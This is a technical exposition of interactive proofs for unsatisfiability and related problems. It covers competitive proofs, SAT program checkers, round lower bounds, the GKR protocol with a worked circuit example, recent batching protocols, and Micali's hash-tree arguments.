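A prover that can decide whether formulas are satisfiable can easily prove that a formula is satisfiable. It fixes the variables one at a time and checks after each step whether the rest can still be satisfied. For the small formula without its last clause, it finds that x = 0 works, that y = 0 then fails, and that z = 0 fails after it sets y = 1. It sends the assignment x = 0, y = 1, z = 1 after asking only a few yes-or-no questions.

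For an unsatisfiable formula, the same questions always get the answer no. The formula is unsatisfiable if it is unsatisfiable both with x = 0 and with x = 1, so one claim becomes two, and after n variables there are 2ⁿ claims. The sum-check protocol merges the two claims into one about a value such as x = 5. But a formula has no truth value at x = 5, so a device that only decides satisfiability can't answer the merged question.

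*The Complexity of Decision versus Search* (Bellare and Goldwasser, 1994) calls an interactive proof for a problem competitive if its honest prover runs in randomized polynomial time with an oracle that decides that problem. The prover may ask the oracle about claims other than the one it is proving, so the definition does not guarantee that an easy claim takes little computation to prove. Competitive proofs exist for complete problems of NP and PSPACE. For coNP-complete problems, every known interactive proof needs an honest prover that can do more than decide the problem.

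The main example comes from number theory. A number x is a quadratic residue modulo N if it is the square of some number modulo N. Modulo 15, the residues among the numbers that share no factor with 15 are 1 and 4, so 2 is a non-residue. To check this, the verifier picks a random r, such as 7, and sends either r² = 4 or 2r² = 8 without revealing which. The prover can tell which it was by deciding whether the number it received is a residue. If x were a residue, both kinds of message would be random residues, and a prover could only guess. The probability of guessing correctly in all of 20 repetitions is about one in a million.

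A prover can show that x is a residue by sending a square root, but every known proof of this fact, interactive or not, requires a prover that can factor N. Nobody knows how to factor N with an oracle that only recognizes residues. There is an exception when N is a product of a fixed number of primes. Unlike a decider for satisfiability, which can prove the positive answer but not, as far as anyone knows, the negative one, a decider for quadratic residues can prove the negative answer but is not known to be able to prove the positive one.

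*Languages that are easier than their proofs* (Beigel, Bellare and colleagues, 1991) shows that some problems in NP have no competitive proof, under a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The assumption is that some problem in nondeterministic double-exponential time (meaning its solutions can be checked in double-exponential time) has no randomized algorithm that runs in double-exponential time. Bellare and Goldwasser, who give the construction in detail, take such a problem and pad each input y with zeros until its length is 2^(2^|y|), where |y| is the number of bits in y. Checking a solution now takes time polynomial in the length of the padded input, so the padded problem is in NP.

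The padding leaves very few inputs that could be true claims. Up to a length of 2³² bits, there are only 63 candidates. Suppose the padded problem had a competitive proof. A machine without the oracle could run the prover and verifier together and try every combination of oracle answers. The 63 candidates give 2⁶³ combinations, which is less than the square of the input length. One combination is right, so a true claim leads to acceptance. For a false claim, every combination amounts to a cheating prover, and soundness makes it very unlikely that any of them succeeds after enough repetitions of the protocol. The padded problem would therefore be in BPP, and removing the padding would contradict the assumption.

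These problems were constructed to prove the theorem. They are not NP-complete, since every NP-complete problem has a competitive proof. Their true claims all have short certificates, but a prover with the oracle cannot find them. So the theorem rules out a general method for turning deciders into provers, but it does not settle whether UNSAT has a competitive proof.

### Can a SAT solver check itself?

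Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan asked a closely related question about software. A program checker for a problem is a fast randomized algorithm that receives an input and a program meant to solve the problem. It may run the program on any inputs. If the program is correct on every input, the checker must output the right answer with high probability. If the program is wrong on the given input, the checker must, with high probability, either report an error or find the right answer.

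A checker can confirm a SAT solver's answer that a formula is satisfiable by using the solver to fix variables one at a time and then testing the resulting assignment. Nobody knows how to confirm an answer of "unsatisfiable" just by querying the solver on other formulas, though solvers that write down a refutation avoid this problem when the refutation is short enough to read. Blum and Kannan left open whether SAT has a checker. Mahmoody and Xiao (2009) wrote, in a version of *On the Power of Randomized Reductions and the Checkability of SAT* dated November 2010, that the question had been open for twenty years and that there was no widely held belief about the answer.

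A competitive proof for UNSAT would give a checker for SAT. Its honest prover needs randomized polynomial time and an oracle for SAT (BPP^NP). The checker could run the verifier and this prover, using the program under test for the prover's oracle queries. If the program is correct, the verifier accepts every unsatisfiable formula. If the program wrongly calls a formula unsatisfiable, the prover and program together act as a cheating prover, and the verifier rejects with high probability because the proof is sound.

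The converse isn't known. A checker only has to catch a fixed program, which always gives the same answer to the same question, whereas a cheating prover can adapt its answers to the verifier's earlier questions.

Haitner, Mahmoody and Xiao (2009), in *A New Sampling Protocol and Applications to Basing Cryptographic Primitives*, showed that UNSAT has an interactive proof with a BPP^NP prover, and so SAT has a checker, if there is a reduction from SAT to finding collisions in a hash function. A hash function compresses long inputs into short outputs, and it is collision-resistant if nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. Cryptographers would like to prove that such functions are secure as long as NP is hard. The usual kind of proof is a reduction, an efficient randomized algorithm that decides SAT with the help of any device that finds collisions. The theorem holds even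 if the reduction chooses each question based on earlier answers. But nobody has found such a reduction, so the result does not provide a usable prover.

Their technique does not extend to one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Cryptographers regard these as a more basic tool. Mahmoody and Xiao covered this case with a different argument and a weaker conclusion. They proved that if a randomized reduction can decide SAT using any device that inverts a one-way function, then SAT has a checker. They did not obtain an interactive proof for UNSAT with a BPP^NP prover.

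Their argument extends Richard Beigel's theorem that if two problems reduce to each other by randomized algorithms with oracles, then either both have checkers or neither does. Anyone can easily test an inverter for a one-way function by applying the function to the inverter's answer and comparing the result with the inverter's input. The same reasoning applies to search problems that always have a solution and whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding a Nash equilibrium of a game (a choice of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone). If an oracle for one of these problems let a randomized algorithm decide SAT, SAT would have a checker.

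Mahmoody and Xiao take their results as evidence that such reductions will be hard to find with standard techniques, since each would solve a problem that had been open for two decades. They do not treat the results as evidence for or against the existence of a checker. The most obvious design for a checker faces another obstacle. The sum-check verifier works by moving from the given formula to random points, where a wrong answer would show up. Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan showed that if a reduction could solve SAT on every formula by sending all its questions at once to an oracle that is right only on most random inputs, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level. A checker for SAT would have to get around this, for instance by choosing each question after seeing the earlier answers.

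### How many rounds a proof for coNP needs

Other theorems limit how short the conversation can be. They apply to provers of any power, including the weaker prover in any future protocol for UNSAT. Constant-round proofs for all of coNP would put coNP inside AM, and the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse by steps much like those for circuit provers.

Selman and Sengupta extended the limit to interactive proofs with polylogarithmically many rounds, meaning a fixed power of log n. If every coNP claim had such a proof, the exponential hierarchy (an exponential-time analogue of the polynomial hierarchy) would collapse to its third level.

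The proof first shortens the conversation to two moves, in which Arthur tosses all his coins and Merlin replies once. If the original protocol has m moves of at most l bits each, the short version needs about lᵐ⁻¹ coin tosses, up to a factor that depends on m. Ten moves of 1,000 bits already give around 10²⁷. For polylogarithmic m, the number is more than polynomial but far below exponential. Further repetition makes the probability of an error on any given input of length n so small that some single coin sequence gives the right result for all 2ⁿ inputs of that length. If a machine is given this sequence in advance, it can check an ordinary certificate for every true coNP claim, which implies the collapse.

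The same consequence would follow if UNSAT had an interactive proof in which the prover sends only polylogarithmically many bits, because a prover that sends b bits in total takes part in at most b rounds. Provers that send this little do exist for other problems. For example, a prover can show that two graphs are not relabelled copies of each other by sending one bit.

The sum-check protocol uses about n rounds for n variables. Babai and Moran's speedup theorem can halve the number of messages, and it can be applied any fixed number of times, so n/10 rounds are also enough. Treating each block of about log₂ n variables as a single variable with about n possible values reduces the number of rounds to about n/log₂ n. With 1,000 variables, blocks of ten give 100 rounds. The messages get longer, but the verifier can still read them in polynomial time. The collapse theorems do not rule out a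 protocol with far fewer rounds, such as √n.

In *On Interactive Proofs with a Laconic Prover*, Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson (2002) showed that there is unlikely to be a general way to reduce the number of messages in an interactive proof by more than a constant factor. They assume that counting satisfying assignments is hard for a certain class of constant-round proofs, even ones that take subexponential time. Under this assumption, for every well-behaved function m(n), some problem has a proof with m(n) messages but no proof in which the number of messages grows more slowly than m(n). Their theorem does not establish whether UNSAT is such a problem.

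Shortening or simplifying a protocol can also make the honest prover's work harder. For example, a standard method converts any interactive proof into one in which the verifier shows all its coin tosses. Goldreich writes that the converted prover is no longer efficient, even if the original was, and that this seems unavoidable.

### What the theorems leave open for a single formula

All these theorems concern UNSAT as a whole. If BPP does not contain NP, then every protocol with a polynomial-time prover fails for infinitely many formulas, because the programs could include a finite list of exceptions. But the theorem does not identify any of these formulas or imply that they are common. Many unsatisfiable formulas have short refutations, which a prover can send without interaction once it has found them.

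The distinction between polynomial and exponential time does not apply to a single formula, because both terms describe how running time grows as formulas get longer. A prover that takes 2^(n/1000) steps on a formula with n variables runs in exponential time, yet it needs only about a million steps for 20,000 variables. A polynomial-time prover that takes n¹⁰ steps needs 10³⁰ steps for only 1,000 variables.

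The theorems also do not describe typical formulas. Mahmoody and Xiao list as an open problem whether P ≠ NP implies that some NP problem is hard on average. So no one has ruled out that P differs from NP and a polynomial-time prover still succeeds on nearly all the unsatisfiable formulas that any efficient process generates.

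## Protocols in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time

A polynomial-time prover probably cannot handle all of UNSAT, but it can prove many claims that a computer can decide in polynomial time. Such proofs are useful only if the verifier is too slow to decide the claim alone. Chen and colleagues therefore compare the running times of both parties with that of the computation being checked. If that computation takes T steps, an interactive proof is doubly efficient when the honest prover's time is at most polynomial in T and the verifier's time is much smaller than T. This definition also covers computations that take longer than polynomial time. Goldreich's stricter version, from the first section, requires a polynomial-time prover and an almost-linear-time verifier.

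### Universal claims with polynomially many cases

Some universal claims have short certificates that a prover can find quickly. One example is "no way of routing water through these pipes delivers more than 50 litres per second". Its certificate is a set of pipes that have a total capacity of 50 litres per second and whose removal would cut off the source from the destination. A polynomial-time algorithm finds such a set, and checking it takes about as long as reading the description of the network.

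The claim "no three people in this network all know each other" has no such obvious certificate, but the sum-check protocol can prove it. With 1,024 people, ten bits identify each person, so 30 binary variables describe a choice of three. The prover takes a polynomial that equals 1 if the three people all know each other and 0 otherwise, and shows that its sum over all choices is 0. The sum has about a billion terms, which an ordinary computer can handle. The verifier only has to evaluate the polynomial at one random point, which takes little more than one pass through the list of acquaintances.

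Goldreich and Rothblum's *Simple Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems for Locally-Characterizable Sets* gives this protocol for groups of any fixed size t. For n people, the prover's time is about nᵗ and the verifier's is almost linear in the size of the network. The paper also extends the protocol to any universal claim made up of nᶜ local conditions, where each condition depends on a few positions of the input and can be tested by a small formula. The prover's time is then about nᶜ⁺¹. Exhaustive search already takes polynomial time for all of these claims.

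Even in these protocols, the prover may be slower than the best decision algorithm. Fast matrix multiplication can count groups of three in about n^2.4 steps, while the sum-check prover takes about n³. Hirahara and Shimizu (2020), in *Nearly Optimal Average-Case Complexity of Counting Bicliques Under SETH*, avoided this slowdown for a related problem, counting the places where each of *a* nodes is linked to each of *b* others. Their honest prover only needs to solve the same counting problem on a polylogarithmic number of graphs, so it can use the fastest counting algorithm available.

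### The GKR protocol on a small circuit

The clique protocol works because a single polynomial, which the verifier can evaluate quickly, describes every case. In most computations, however, later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Protocols before 2008 turned the whole computation into one algebraic expression, and their provers needed more than polynomial time even for computations that use only logarithmic memory. In *Delegating Computation*, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017) removed the need for this extra time by treating the computation as a circuit and checking it one layer at a time. They first presented the protocol, known as GKR after their initials, in 2008 and published the journal version in 2015.

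The circuit for (3 × 2) + (5 × 1) = 11 has three layers. Layer 0 is the output, an addition gate with the value 11. Layer 1 has two multiplication gates with the values 6 and 5, and layer 2 holds the inputs 3, 2, 5 and 1. The verifier knows the inputs and the wiring, and the prover claims that the output is 11. The verifier could evaluate a circuit this small without the prover, but the same steps work for layers with millions of gates.

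**Layer polynomials.** The parties number the gates of each layer in binary and treat the binary digits as variables. A layer's polynomial has degree at most 1 in each variable and gives each gate's value at that gate's number. Only one polynomial meets these conditions. For layer 1 it is V₁(z) = 6 − z, since V₁(0) = 6 and V₁(1) = 5. For the four inputs, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11, it is

V₂(b, c) = 3 + 2b − c − 3bc

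**Wiring polynomials.** These describe which gates feed which, and they do not depend on the inputs. The polynomial add₁(u, v) = (1 − u)v is 1 for u = 0 and v = 1, the two gates that the output gate adds, and 0 for the other three combinations. For the multiplication gates, the polynomial is

mult₂(z, b, c, b′, c′) = (1 − c) · c′ · [(1 − z)(1 − b)(1 − b′) + z · b · b′]

On zero-one inputs, it is 1 exactly when gate z of layer 1 multiplies input (b, c) by input (b′, c′).

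**The layer equation.** Each layer's polynomial is a sum over pairs of gates in the layer below:

Vᵢ₋₁(z) = Σ [ addᵢ(z, u, v) · (Vᵢ(u) + Vᵢ(v)) + multᵢ(z, u, v) · Vᵢ(u) · Vᵢ(v) ]

Here u and v run over all gate numbers in layer i. When z is the number of a gate, the wiring polynomials leave only the term for the two gates that feed it. Both sides have degree at most 1 in each digit of z, so they also agree when z is not a gate number. (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's own equation has an extra sum over the gates of layer i − 1, which lets them use wiring polynomials of higher degree.)

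The output layer has a single gate, so it needs no z. By the equation, 11 is the sum of (1 − u)v · (V₁(u) + V₁(v)) over the four zero-one settings of u and v, and the parties run the sum-check protocol on this sum, modulo 101. The honest prover first sends (1 − U)(11 − U), whose values at 0 and 1 are 11 and 0, which add up to 11 as required. The verifier sends the challenge 2, and the new claim is −9. The prover then sends −V(10 − V), whose values at 0 and 1 are 0 and −9. The verifier sends the challenge 3, and the claim becomes −21.

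To finish, the verifier needs add₁(2, 3), V₁(2) and V₁(3). It calculates add₁(2, 3) = −3 itself, but it cannot calculate the other two without working through the circuit, so the prover sends V₁(2) = 4 and V₁(3) = 3. These values pass the check because −3 · (4 + 3) = −21.

**Merging two claims.** The verifier started with one claim about layer 0 and now has two about layer 1. If the number of claims doubled at every layer, a circuit with D layers would end with 2ᴰ claims. To prevent this, the parties merge the two claims into one, much as Lund and colleagues merged claims about two matrices. The points 2 and 3 lie on the line 2 + t, at t = 0 and t = 1. The prover sends the restriction of V₁ to this line, q(t) = 4 − t. The verifier checks that q(0) = 4 and q(1) = 3, picks a random t, say 2, and keeps only the claim that V₁(4) = q(2) = 2.

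There is no gate number 4. By the layer equation, V₁(4) is −3 times the first gate's value plus 4 times the second gate's value, which is −18 + 20 = 2. A second sum-check, with one round for each of b, c, b′ and c′, reduces this claim to the inputs:

| Round | Honest prover's message | Verifier's check | Challenge | New claimed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3 + 2B)(10B − 6) | −18 + 20 = 2 | 2 | 98 |
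| 2 | 98(1 − C)² | 98 + 0 = 98 | 3 | 392 = 89 |
| 3 | 28(3 + 5B′)(2 − B′) | 168 + 224 = 392 | 3 | −504 = 1 |
| 4 | 504C′(9 − 10C′) | 0 − 504 = −504 | 2 | −11,088 = 22 |

The prover now claims that V₂(2, 3) = −14 and V₂(3, 2) = −11. The wiring polynomial at these points is −72, and −72 · (−14) · (−11) = −11,088, so the check succeeds. The parties merge the two claims along the line (2 + t, 3 − t), where V₂ equals 3t² − 14. The challenge t = 5 reduces the two claims to one, V₂(7, −2) = 61. The verifier knows the inputs, so it can calculate 3 + 14 + 2 + 42 = 61 and accept.

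A prover that claimed an output of 12 would need a lucky challenge to succeed, as in the plain sum-check protocol. The degrees of the messages here add up to 15, so with a prime as small as 101 its chance of success would be at most 15/101, or about 15%. In general, Goldwasser and colleagues bound this probability by 7mDδ/|F|, where m is the number of digits in a gate number, D is the depth, δ is the degree of the wiring polynomials and |F| is the number of field elements.

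### Size, depth and wiring

For a circuit with S gates, depth D and an input of length n, the honest prover's time is polynomial in S, and the verifier's time is n times a polynomial in D and log S. The number of bits they exchange is about D times a power of log S.

The prover's time is polynomial because each sum runs over gates instead of assignments. A gate number has about log₂ S bits, so a sum over pairs of gates has at most about S² terms. An implementation can skip most pairs because they feed no common gate. The prover also needs the value of every gate, which it gets by running the computation once.

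The verifier checks the circuit one layer at a time, so its work grows with the circuit's depth. In a circuit with 20 layers of a million gates each, a layer takes about 40 rounds of sum-check and one merging step, so the whole proof takes about 800 rounds. If each of a million steps needs the result of the previous one, the circuit has at least a million layers, and the verifier does more work than someone who repeats the computation. So GKR saves the verifier time only on computations that can be split among many processors. These include the problems in NC, which have circuits of polynomial size and a depth of at most some power of log n. For NC problems with suitably regular circuits, the verifier's time is almost linear in n.

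The verifier also has to evaluate the wiring polynomials, although it may not have time to read the circuit. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that a short program can print the circuit using about log S bits of memory. The prover then evaluates the wiring polynomials for the verifier and proves the results with a simpler version of the same protocol. Goldreich replaces this proof with a universal circuit, which builds the required circuit and then runs it. The universal circuit's wiring is so regular that the verifier can evaluate the polynomials directly.

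For a circuit without a short description, the verifier can choose its random challenges and evaluate the wiring polynomials before it knows the input. This preparation takes time polynomial in S. The verifier can use the results for only one proof, because the prover learns the challenges during the proof and reusing them would break soundness.

### Long computations that use little memory

Any computation with M bits of memory can be turned into a shallow circuit by repeatedly squaring a table. The computation has at most about 2ᴹ possible states, and the table has a row and a column for each state and records which state follows which in one step. Multiplying the table by itself gives the states reachable in two steps, squaring the result gives those reachable in four, and M squarings cover 2ᴹ steps. Each squaring needs a circuit of depth about M, so the total depth is about M², but the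 circuit has 2^O(M) gates.

Berger, Goyal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* that GKR, applied to this circuit, gives a new proof of Shamir's theorem. The prover's time is 2^O(M), down from 2^Ω(M log M) for the original prover, and it is polynomial when M is about log n. But for a computation that takes a million steps and uses 1,000 bits of memory, the prover would still have to handle more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ gates.

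Later protocols are designed so that the prover runs in time polynomial in T, the actual number of steps in the computation. The prover first splits the computation by sending the machine's state at λ − 1 evenly spaced moments, which replaces one claim about T steps with λ claims about T/λ steps each. The verifier would gain nothing by checking every short claim separately. Checking a random sample would work only if many of the claims were false, and a cheating prover needs only one false claim. So the verifier needs a way to check many claims together with much less work than checking each one separately.

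Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum found such a method in 2016. It applies to unambiguous proofs, in which, at each point, only one reply from the prover leaves more than a small probability of acceptance. They obtained doubly efficient proofs for computations that use polynomial memory and take up to n^((log n)^δ) steps, for a small constant δ. If the computation takes polynomial time and uses less than about √n bits of memory, the proof needs only a constant number of rounds, and the verifier runs in almost linear time.

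Berger and colleagues extended the limit to n^O(√(log n / log log n)) steps. In their method, each level of splitting multiplies the number of rounds by a power of log n and the length of each message by roughly the current number of rounds, so after L levels the messages have grown by a factor of about (log n)^O(L²). If each level divides the running time by n, L levels handle nᴸ steps. The messages stay polynomial in length as long as L is at most about √(log n / log log n), which gives the exponent in the limit.

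Chen and colleagues reached n^O(log n) steps in June 2026. They found that proofs which use batching as a ready-made component would have trouble handling longer computations. Proving k claims together would then have to take only 1 + o(1) times as much communication as proving one, because even a constant-factor increase becomes too large when repeated at every level. Their own protocol instead works directly on the machine's states.

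### How the 2026 protocol catches a single false step

Suppose the prover has k claims, each of the form "the machine goes from this state to that state in T steps". These claims can be arranged in a matrix with one row per claim. The first and last entries of a row are the claimed start and end states, and the entries between them are the states that the machine would actually pass through from that start. The verifier doesn't have time to read this matrix. If a claim is false, its row contains a false step, and the aim is to make this error affect many rows so that the verifier can find it by sampling.

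1. **Checksums.** The prover sends a short checksum for each column. If two different columns each differ from the true column in at most d entries, their checksums must differ. For d = 1, two numbers are enough: the sum of the entries and the sum of each entry times its row number. A column with the entries 4, 7 and 1 has the checksum 12 and 4 + 14 + 3 = 21. Two different columns that are each one change away from the true one differ from each other in at most two rows, i and j. If their sums agree, the differences must be e and −e, and the weighted sums then differ by e(i − j), which is not 0. In general, a checksum needs 2d numbers.

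2. **Shorter time spans.** Neighbouring entries of the matrix give kλ claims about T/λ steps each. The parties run the whole protocol on these shorter claims, but the verifier does not look at the matrix. It ends with a simple condition that the matrix has to satisfy.

3. **Proximity testing.** An interactive proof of proximity lets a verifier read only a few positions of a long input. If the input has a certain property, the honest prover can convince the verifier. If the input differs in many places from every input with the property, no prover is likely to succeed. Here the property is that the matrix matches the checksums and satisfies the condition from the previous step. The test leaves a new condition on only about k/d rows.

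4. **Fewer instances.** The parties run the protocol again on the claims that belong to these rows, together with the new condition.

The soundness argument has two cases. In the first, a cheating prover sends checksums that fit the true matrix only after changes in more than d rows. The true matrix is then far from having the required property, so the proximity test works. In the second, the checksums fit exactly one matrix within d rows of the true one, and the prover has in effect committed to it. This matrix has the same start and end states as the original claims, and one of those claims is false, so the matrix must contain a false shorter claim. By the soundness of the protocol on shorter claims, it almost certainly fails the condition from step 2. Then no matrix close to the true one has the required property, so the proximity test works again.

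Each run starts two smaller runs, one with shorter time spans and one with fewer claims. When the time span is short enough, the computation is shallow and the parties finish with GKR. Chen and colleagues set d = λ. If T = λˡ, the number of runs is then about the l-th Catalan number, which grows roughly like 4ˡ. Reducing λ adds levels, but increasing it makes the messages longer. The best balance is λ = 2^√(log T), which gives l = √(log T). The verifier then takes time about M² · 2^O(√(log T)), and the prover takes time polynomial in T and M. When T = n^(log n), 2^√(log T) equals n, so the factor 2^O(√(log T)) in the verifier's time is polynomial in n. For much longer computations, it grows faster than any polynomial in n.

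### Limits on what a fast prover and a fast verifier can do

As earlier sections explained, every problem with a polynomial-time honest prover is in BPP. A fast verifier also limits the memory needed to decide the problem. Goldreich shows that every problem with a doubly efficient interactive proof, in his stricter sense, is in BPP ∩ DSPACE(ℓ), where ℓ is an almost linear function and DSPACE(ℓ) is the class of problems a deterministic machine can decide with about ℓ(n) bits of memory. A verifier that runs in almost linear time can toss only almost linearly many coins and exchange only almost linearly many bits with the prover, so the method that puts IP inside PSPACE, going through all possible conversations, needs only almost linear memory. If some polynomial-time problem requires n² bits of memory, then it has no doubly efficient proof of this kind.

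The machine that goes through all conversations may take exponential time, so the theorem gives one fast algorithm and another that uses little memory, but no single algorithm that does both. The protocol of Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum needs a computation that is both fast and uses less than about √n bits of memory. Goldreich lists as open whether the memory limit can be raised from √n to n, and whether every problem with a doubly efficient proof has an algorithm that uses polynomial time and almost linear memory. The second seems doubtful, since GKR covers circuits of linear depth and polynomial size, and no one knows how to evaluate all of these within both bounds.

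### GKR applied to exhaustive search

GKR also works for circuits of exponential size, including one that evaluates a formula on all 2ⁿ assignments. Such a circuit contains a copy of the formula for each assignment and combines the results with a tree of "or" gates. It is shallow despite its size, because the copies run in parallel and the tree has only n layers.

Take a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses of three literals each. Combining the literals of a clause takes two layers, combining the clauses takes nine, and the tree takes 100, for a total of 111. A gate number has at most 111 bits, so the sum-checks take fewer than 25,000 rounds. All copies of the formula have the same wiring, and the bottom layer lists the literals' values under every assignment, so the verifier can evaluate the polynomials it needs without help. The verifier could finish in seconds on an ordinary computer,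 but the prover has to compute about 1,200 gates in each of 2¹⁰⁰ copies, or about 1.5 × 10³³ gates.

In general, the verifier's time is polynomial in n and the length of the formula, and the prover's is 2^O(n). Under Chen and colleagues' definition, this is a doubly efficient proof because the prover's time is polynomial in the size of the search. "Efficient" only compares the prover with the computation it proves. For an arbitrary universal claim, exhaustive search may be the only computation sure to settle it, and GKR then requires at least as much computation as the plain sum-check protocol.

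A better protocol may not reduce the prover's running time much for the hardest formulas. Hirahara and Shimizu base their results on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis. Its randomized form implies that for every ε > 0 there is a clause length k such that no randomized algorithm decides the satisfiability of all formulas with clauses of length k in (2 − ε)ⁿ steps. An honest prover that needed only (2 − ε)ⁿ steps would provide such an algorithm. If the hypothesis is true, the sum-check prover's time of about 2ⁿ is close to the best possible in the worst case. The hypothesis is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, and researchers are less sure of it.

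For easier formulas, the prover could instead prove that a particular run of a SAT solver was correct. A circuit has a fixed size for all inputs of a given length, so GKR on exhaustive search takes the same amount of work for an easy formula as for a hard one of the same length. The protocol of Chen and colleagues covers a single run, so the prover's time is polynomial in the number of steps the solver takes and the memory it uses. But the verifier's time grows with the square of that memory. If a solver takes 10¹² steps and uses 125 megabytes, or 10⁹ bits, the square is 10¹⁸, so the verifier would finish much sooner by running the solver itself.

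## What the prover saves when only efficient cheaters are considered

Interactive arguments are sound only against cheaters with limited computing power, unlike the protocols described so far, which are sound against all cheaters. With this weaker guarantee, any algorithm that decides a universal claim in T steps can be turned into a protocol in which the honest prover's time is polynomial in T. The verifier's time is polynomial in log T and the length of the claim, however much memory the algorithm uses.

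Joe Kilian published the main construction in 1992. It applies to claims in NP and assumes the prover already holds a certificate. *Computationally Sound Proofs* (Micali, 2000) replaced the certificate with a record of an algorithm's run. A universal claim may have no short certificate, but running any algorithm that decides the claim produces such a record.

### How the prover commits to a run

Suppose a solver takes T steps to find that a formula is unsatisfiable. The full record of its run lists the solver's state after every step. Checking the whole record takes at least as long as running the solver, and a few random checks could miss a single false step.

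The prover therefore rewrites the record as a probabilistically checkable proof, a longer string that a verifier can test by reading a few random places. The test always accepts the encoding of a correct record. If the claim about the run is false, the test rejects any string with probability at least 1/2, so k independent tests reduce a cheater's chance of success to at most 2⁻ᵏ. The number of places each test reads is polynomial in log T and the length of the claim.

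The verifier does not have time to receive the whole string. If the prover only answered questions about individual positions, a cheater could always succeed by inventing answers to fit each set of questions. The prover therefore has to commit to the string before it learns which positions the verifier will read.

The prover commits to the string with a hash tree, which Ralph Merkle invented. It cuts the string into blocks, hashes them in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one short value, the root, is left. With eight blocks numbered 0 to 7, the prover opens block 3 by sending it together with block 2, the hash value above blocks 0 and 1, and the hash value above blocks 4 to 7. The verifier computes three hashes and compares the last one with the root. A cheater would have to find a collision to open block 3 with two different contents.

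The conversation has four messages:

1. The verifier sends a random key that selects a hash function.
2. The prover builds the tree and sends the root.
3. The verifier sends the random places it wants to read.
4. The prover opens the blocks that contain them.

### What each party pays

The honest prover runs the solver, encodes the record, builds the tree and opens the blocks, each in time polynomial in T. Micali writes that the total time can grow linearly with T, although his definition allows any polynomial. He warns that the construction may be impractical because it works with records of Turing machines, a very simple theoretical model of a computer.

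Suppose the solver takes 10¹² steps and the encoded record fills 2⁴⁵ blocks of 32 bytes, about 35 blocks per step. A machine that performs a billion steps or hashes per second runs the solver in 17 minutes and builds the tree in about ten hours, not counting encoding time. The prover needs about a million gigabytes to store the encoded record, unless it recomputes parts of it when needed. If the verifier reads 10,000 places, the prover sends about 15 megabytes, and the verifier computes 450,000 hashes in well under a second.

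The solver's memory hardly affects the verifier. If the solver has 10⁹ bits of memory, a record of the entire memory after each of 10¹² steps has 10²¹ bits. The base-2 logarithm of this number is about 70, compared with about 40 for the number of steps.

### The limit on the cheater

Certificates for false claims exist in such a system, but they are very hard to find. The verifier therefore has to assume that the hash function is secure and that the prover has not done enough computation to break it. If P equalled NP, cheaters could find collisions efficiently, and the four-message protocol would no longer be sound.

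The parties also need longer hashes when the honest prover's computation is long. Random guessing finds a collision in a hash function with 256-bit outputs after about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than a prover that runs a solver for 2⁴⁰ steps could make. But a prover that can search through 2¹⁰⁰ assignments needs only about 270 million times as much computation to find a collision. Micali suggests choosing the hash length so that a cheater would need about T^(log T) steps, which is 2¹⁶⁰⁰ for T = 2⁴⁰. If collisions are exponentially hard to find, the longer hashes increase the honest prover's work only by a factor polynomial in log T.

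Micali also reduced the conversation to a single message by having the prover hash the root and use the result as the verifier's random choices. A cheater can now try many roots in private, but each has only a tiny chance of leading to convenient choices. Micali proved soundness in the random oracle model, in which all parties can query a perfectly random function. A cheater that makes at most 2^(k/8) queries succeeds with probability at most 2^(−k/16), even if P equals NP. With k = 1,000, this allows 2¹²⁵ queries and a success probability of about 2⁻⁶². In practice, an ordinary hash function has to replace the random one, and the proof does not cover this step. Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi constructed artificial systems for which every such replacement fails.

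### Formulas that one algorithm refutes quickly

In a formula with 1,000 variables, the clauses on 40 of the variables may already contradict each other. A solver that tries those 40 variables first then has to examine at most 2⁴⁰, or about 10¹², assignments. The sum-check prover computes sums that also depend on the other clauses, so it may have to add as many as 2⁹⁹⁹ terms for its first message. In an argument, the prover runs the solver and proves that it did so correctly. It can switch to a better solver without changing the protocol.

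| Protocol | Honest prover's time | Verifier's time | Sound against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-check on a formula with n variables | about 2ⁿ, unless the formula's structure simplifies the sums | polynomial in the formula's length | all provers |
| Protocol of Chen and colleagues on a run with T steps and M bits of memory | polynomial in T and M | about M² · 2^O(√(log T)) | all provers |
| Hash-tree argument on the same run | polynomial in T | polynomial in the formula's length and log T | provers that cannot find collisions |

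Micali requires the prover's running time to be polynomial in the time the algorithm takes on the particular claim, a property he calls feasible completeness. Bellare and Goldwasser's competitive proofs do not guarantee this property.

The argument shows only that a particular program produced a particular output. If a bug makes the solver report that a satisfiable formula is unsatisfiable, the prover can still prove that the solver gave this answer, which will mislead a verifier that trusts the solver. To avoid this, the solver can write down a refutation, and the prover can encode the refutation instead of the run. The verifier then only has to trust a simple program that checks refutations. The same encoding works because it applies to any string that a polynomial-time program can check, however long the string is. But some solvers do not produce a refutation, or produce one much longer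 than their run.

### Formulas that no known algorithm refutes quickly

If the best known algorithm needs about 2ⁿ steps, T is also about 2ⁿ. For a formula with 100 variables, the prover has to carry out about 2¹⁰⁰ steps before it can start building the tree. The argument reduces the work of convincing the verifier to a polynomial factor, but, as earlier sections explained, no honest prover can avoid deciding the claim.

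Micali calls his proofs a "quite effective way" to prove claims from coNP-complete problems, but they are effective relative to T, the running time of the computation that decides the claim. Verifiers gain a lot, since even a run of 2ⁿ steps has a certificate of polynomial length. In one of Micali's examples, a computer searches for several years to prove a lemma that no sparse graph with fewer than fifty nodes has a certain property. The mathematicians could publish a short certificate with the lemma, so that readers would not have to repeat the search or take the result on trust.

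### Checking a solver's negative answers

Micali also used these certificates to check programs for NP-complete problems, in a weaker sense than Blum and Kannan's program checkers. Given a formula F, a decision algorithm D and a random string, his checker builds a second formula G. A satisfying assignment of G encodes a certificate that D found F unsatisfiable.

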